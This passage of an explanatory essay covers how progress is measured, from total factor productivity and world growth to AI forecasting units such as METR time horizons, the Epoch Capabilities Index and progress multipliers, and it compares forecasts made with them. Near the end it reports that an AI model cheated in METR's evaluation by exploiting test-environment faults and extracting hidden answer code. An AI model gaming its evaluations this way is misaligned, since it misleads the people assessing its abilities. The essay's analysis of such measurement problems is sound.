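where α is capital's share of income, usually about 0.3. If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, TFP has grown by 3 − 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.4%. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon gives these rates for the United States:

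| Period | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 0.46% |
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% |

Later figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics are higher. Since 2019, growth for private businesses outside farming has been closer to 1% a year than to Gordon's last rate, though that is still only about half the pace of 1920 to 1970.

If TFP grows in a straight line, as Philippon argues, its percentage growth should fall over time. But the same yearly gain as in 1920–1970 would have produced growth of about 1.1% a year between 1970 and 1994, and the actual rate was half that, so progress slowed even by Philippon's standard. Any mistake in measuring output, capital or labour also ends up in TFP. If statisticians miss the value of free online services, for example, they will record too little progress. And since nobody can measure the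 capital stock of 12,000 BC, TFP can't be calculated for Urban's earlier units.

World figures show a milder slowdown. The energy rates below are approximate.

| Growth per year | Before 1970 | After 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| World product | 4.9% (1950–1970) | 3.5% (to 2019) |
| World product per person | 2.9% (1950–1970) | 2.0% (to 2019) |
| World energy use per person | about 2% (1950–1970) | about 0.6% |
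| American TFP | 1.89% (1920–1970) | 0.64% (to 2014) |

Americans now use less energy per person than they did in 1973, though they are much richer. Morris's index can't help date the slowdown, because it has only one score per century in modern times.

World growth also includes poor countries catching up, which needn't involve new technology. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though growth in world product accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. Growth in the leading economies has therefore been exponential, with no lasting speedup or slowdown. In the United States, income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820.

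Although the data are poor, all the measures that reach back far enough show progress accelerating over the millennia. They disagree about the last half-century, partly because people mean different things by a faster pace. World product grew by about $530 billion a year in the 1960s and $2.2 trillion a year in the 2010s, but its percentage growth rate fell from 5.0% to 3.6%. Computing has improved far faster than world product has grown. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether a forecaster should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent slowdown. Output, energy use and productivity have grown more slowly in percentage terms since about 1970 than in the decades before, which counts against Urban's forecast.

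## Units of progress used to forecast AI

Output, energy use and productivity change too slowly to be useful for predicting what AI models will be able to do next year, so people who forecast AI use other units. The best known is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced in March 2025. Other units are points on an index, or years of progress at some past rate. Each depends on something that stays the same while AI changes, as Fechner's measurements of sensation depended on grams.

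### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person 3 seconds, while a long one, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes 8 hours. They timed professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times.

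For each model, they fitted a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β).

When t equals h the chance is a half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 0.8 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The paper's 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, but they doubled about as fast, every 204 days compared with every 207.

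The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be much wider. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon works out at about 70 minutes, a tenth as long. Part of this gap comes from the formula, which gives almost no chance of failure on very easy tasks. AI models sometimes do fail them, so the fitting procedure makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task under 15 minutes, this better record lowered its 50% horizon to 9 hours.

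"Half the time" is also an average over very different tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in each group could predict whether GPT-5 would succeed much better than by chance.

### Points and years of progress

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing the results of models tested on several of them. The scale is arbitrary, as the site Globaia explains, and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they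 answer. A year of progress at that rate is 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Someone who has used both models may have a sense of how large that gap is, but other people can learn very little from the number.

The scenario *AI 2027* uses a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The fixed baseline is the pace of research without AI, much as Kurzweil counted years of progress at the rate of 2000. But nobody can observe that pace once all the researchers use AI.

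A multiplier also overstates how much faster AI improves, because part of the improvement comes from more computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), which models how AI might speed up AI research, uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons. If a multiplier of 3 applies only to that share, horizons grow 0.46 × 3 + 0.54 = 1.92 times as fast. The paper's range for the share, 31% to 71%, gives 1.6 to 2.4 times.

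The philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse chose a much larger unit in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They ask readers to imagine all the discoveries and inventions from 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years, and argue that AI could cause progress that fast. If those ten years began in 1925, the Moon landing would come in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb would follow the discovery of nuclear fission by about eight months, but elections and treaty negotiations would presumably take as long as they do now.

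This unit is the closest to Urban's, since it concerns the whole world and not just AI models. Anyone can look up what happened between 1925 and 2025, and using the unit doesn't require deciding how fast progress was in any one decade. But to say that a future decade contained "a century of progress", someone would have to judge whether its inventions, though quite different, amounted to as much as those of 1925 to 2025.

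Income growth gives a rough idea of how fast a century of progress in a decade would be. At the American average of 1.7% a year, income per person grows 5.4-fold in a century. The same growth in a decade would require about 18% a year. Measured in doublings of world economic output, more than half of Urban's latest DPU came after 1950, so a century of progress compressed into ten years would be more than half a DPU.

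### A forecast from February 2025

Suppose that on 24 February 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, someone had wanted to predict the longest time horizon any model would have in early February 2026. In its January announcement of an enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes and GPT-4, released almost two years earlier, a horizon of 3.5 minutes.

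The best horizon had grown by 56.5 minutes in 713 days. At the same average rate, it would grow by another 27 minutes, from 60 to 87, in the 346 days before Claude Opus 4.6 came out. METR's March 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months, or 207 days in the revised version. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would double 1.67 times in those 346 days and reach 191 minutes (60 × 2^1.67). METR also suspected that the trend had sped up in 2024, and the revised paper gives a doubling time of 143 days for that year's models.

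| Method | Horizon on 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add the average gain since GPT-4 | 87 minutes |
| Double every 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| Double every 143 days | 5.4 hours |
| METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The straight line was too low by a factor of eight, and the published exponential by a factor of almost four. Going from 60 minutes to 12 hours in 346 days takes a doubling every 97 days.

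On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The 12-hour figure includes it and the 60-minute and 3.5-minute figures do not, but the correction is too small to explain a fourfold miss.

Both ends of the comparison are uncertain for other reasons. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from December 2025, points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of those that took up to two hours and on none of the longer ones, and the curve fitted to the results gave a horizon of 59 minutes. METR later gave an interval of 32 to 106 minutes for the model. Even starting from 106 minutes, the published doubling time gives only 5.6 hours.

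METR's figure for Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, and to about 5 hours 20 minutes after a further, very uncertain adjustment for errors in the human times. Even that is well above 3.2 hours. The forecast would be about right with a high starting point and the lowest adjusted result, but it would be odd to make only the corrections that help it.

A second forecast was also too low. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons for models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning. These horizons were much shorter and doubled only about once a year. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that they could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later the same year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. The estimate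 is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even the lower limit is 8 minutes.

Both forecasts assumed exponential growth, so their errors can't be due to linear extrapolation. They were too low because the growth rate rose. Similarly, most statistical forecasts of energy costs were too high because costs fell faster than their past trend.

### Whether equal steps mean equal change

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses a simple model to show how a small improvement can produce a large change in the horizon. Suppose a task consists of n steps, and a model gets each one right with a chance of 1 − ε. It completes the task half the time when (1 − ε)^n = 1/2, which for small ε means

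n = 0.69 ÷ ε.

If a model's error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, its horizon grows tenfold, from 69 steps to 693. Users will hardly notice the difference when they ask single questions, because accuracy on a single step has risen only from 99% to 99.9%, but the model will now usually finish a 500-step project.

In this model the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. In METR's data it is between a quarter and a tenth, probably because some tasks are much harder for AI than others that take people just as long.

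In October 2026 the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped the assumption and estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth in time horizon from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes includes almost all of the flat stretch.

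They don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those METR now has, and nobody can predict where.

Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI model an ability score that is not expressed in human time. With suitable scaling, these scores almost match the logarithms of METR's time horizons. This helps to explain how Epoch's index can rise in a straight line while time horizons grow exponentially. Epoch uses similar statistics, so each additional point on its index probably corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by a fixed factor, just as each additional point in a chess rating corresponds to multiplying the odds of winning by a fixed factor. Forecasters can therefore describe the same progress in AI as either "linear" or "exponential", depending on which measure they use.

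### Which tasks, which people, which years

Horizon length depends heavily on the kind of work. In a note on limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and clicking than for software and research. One of the paper's main contributors, who wrote the note, puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. Growth rates differ less, at least among similar subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months in science, mathematics and software.

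The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. When METR compared people on tasks from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. The AI models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

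Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are artificial and that the human sample is small and biased towards METR's own peers. A more basic problem is that METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. About a fifth of such estimates miss the true time by more than a factor of four.

Errors of this kind do not necessarily change the trend. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time changes when the errors differ between short and long tasks, or when the mix of tasks changes. Enlarging METR's suite from 170 to 228 tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

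The choice of starting year matters even more. The first two columns below come from METR's January figures, and the others follow from them.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 330-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 5,300-fold |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the middle row because it covers the years in which researchers have applied AI to research. A modeller could give equally sensible reasons for using the longest series or the latest pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies had been rapidly raising the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model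 practises tasks and learns from its successes. Once that share is large, it can't keep multiplying.

Epoch AI finds that its index also accelerated, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. For METR's time horizons, it finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Forecasters have good reason to believe that progress sped up around 2024, but less reason to trust any particular estimate of how much.

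### Exponential, faster or levelling off

*AI 2027* used a time-horizon curve that grew faster than exponentially. METR's note on limitations includes an argument for such a curve. An AI that could do anything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity, so doublings must get shorter at some point. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite in 40 months, ten times the length of the first doubling. METR adds that changing only the assumed speed-up in a forecasting model from the *AI 2027* group can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

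In August 2025 a LessWrong user called tdko argued that the evidence already counted against the faster curve. That curve reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025, and GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. The objection has held up, because Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 70 minutes in February 2026. But the same model's 50% horizon was far above the ordinary exponential, which suggests that the exponential was too slow even though the 80% results count against the faster curve.

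Others expected the curve to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and found that it was steepest on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling. The leading models of that spring and summer had horizons of roughly 94 to 109 minutes on METR's older suite, which implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. METR had already estimated a horizon of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

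The early date is largely due to how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR minimises it in the logarithm of the horizon. Without the logarithm, an error of half an hour counts the same for every model, so the fit depends almost entirely on a few recent models, and GPT-2, with its horizon of 2 seconds, has almost no effect.

Ge and colleagues make a better case with their second model. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The first passes its steepest point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattens. Opus 4.6 was well above both forecasts, but the argument behind the model could still be right. Like Kurzweil's stacked paradigms, it implies that exponential growth will continue only if another advance as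 large as reasoning arrives in time. Ge and colleagues say they mean to offer a plausible alternative, not a rebuttal.

METR thinks a logistic curve fits poorly because the data show no slowdown, though it admits that small differences in early data can greatly change the curve's ceiling.

Newer data would help, but METR's tasks have become too easy to measure newer models reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In October, Nguyen and Fithian still treated that model as the last point on the plot.

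Cheating makes the problem worse. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model often exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden methods, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depends almost entirely on how evaluators count those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
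|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and it relied partly on other benchmarks to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Claims that the trend sped up or slowed down after May 2026 need other evidence.

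### Finding a straight line afterwards

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to forecasts of this kind more generally in a 2021 written debate with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He argued that there are so many things to measure that people can always find one, in hindsight, that rose in a straight line. It is harder to know beforehand which line will stay straight and what its continuation will mean for the abilities people care about. For example, language models' prediction error fell smoothly, but nobody could tell from this when the models would be able to write working programs.

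Christiano replied that he was willing to make predictions in advance. He thought that things people care about and spend money on usually improve fairly smoothly, and he invited Yudkowsky to name quantities he expected to jump, so they could bet on them. One bet was on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. An AI did win gold, which favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, since neither had expected it.

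METR devised the time horizon in 2025 and applied it to models going back to 2019, so the straight line through those years described past progress rather than forecasting it. People also choose scales on which progress looks straight. Epoch AI, for example, uses the logarithm of the horizon when it tests for acceleration, because this makes the figures roughly linear.

However, METR kept adding models after it published its trend, and horizons grew at least as fast as the trend predicted. There would be no reason to expect this if the line had merely been a lucky choice, as in Yudkowsky's objection. But the slope changed, and a forecaster who relied on the original slope was wrong by a factor of almost four within a year. Christiano's kind of forecast got the direction and general shape of the growth right in this case, but it did not reliably predict when any particular horizon would be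 reached.

### From capability to daily life

Urban's time traveller would see what people have bought, built and learned to use, not what the best AI model can do in a test. Time horizons can therefore double several times without bringing the next DPU much closer.

METR's tasks are self-contained, with instructions and a score that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge that a newcomer lacks. AI models do worse on METR's messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, and METR found that their results fall substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. (The trend over time was similar for messy and tidy tasks, so this may delay the effect of AI on such work more than it slows it.)

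Doubling an AI's time horizon doesn't double the amount of work that people can hand over to it. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR can't measure time horizons at a 99% success rate without many more tasks. Even if an AI needs help half as often, its remaining mistakes will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. To estimate from a time horizon how much an AI speeds up research, METR would have to know how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its work and writing code themselves.

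Researchers can also measure the speed-up directly. In a trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. At the time, the leading models had time horizons of about an hour.

METR later repeated the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first group were about 18% faster with AI. The interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. Many participants had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably understated the benefit. Both trials mainly tested tools older than Claude Opus 4.6, and they covered only programming, while a progress multiplier has to include the choice of experiments and the time needed to run them.

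Adoption has been quick for a new technology but slower than the growth in capability. In a survey reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Americans used generative AI for 4.1% of their working hours in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025, an increase of about 40% in nine months. On METR's January figures, the best time horizon more than tripled in the six months from February to August 2025.

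Economic output has changed least. American productivity is growing by about 1% a year, far slower than it would if a century of progress were happening in a decade and income kept up with technology as it did in the past.
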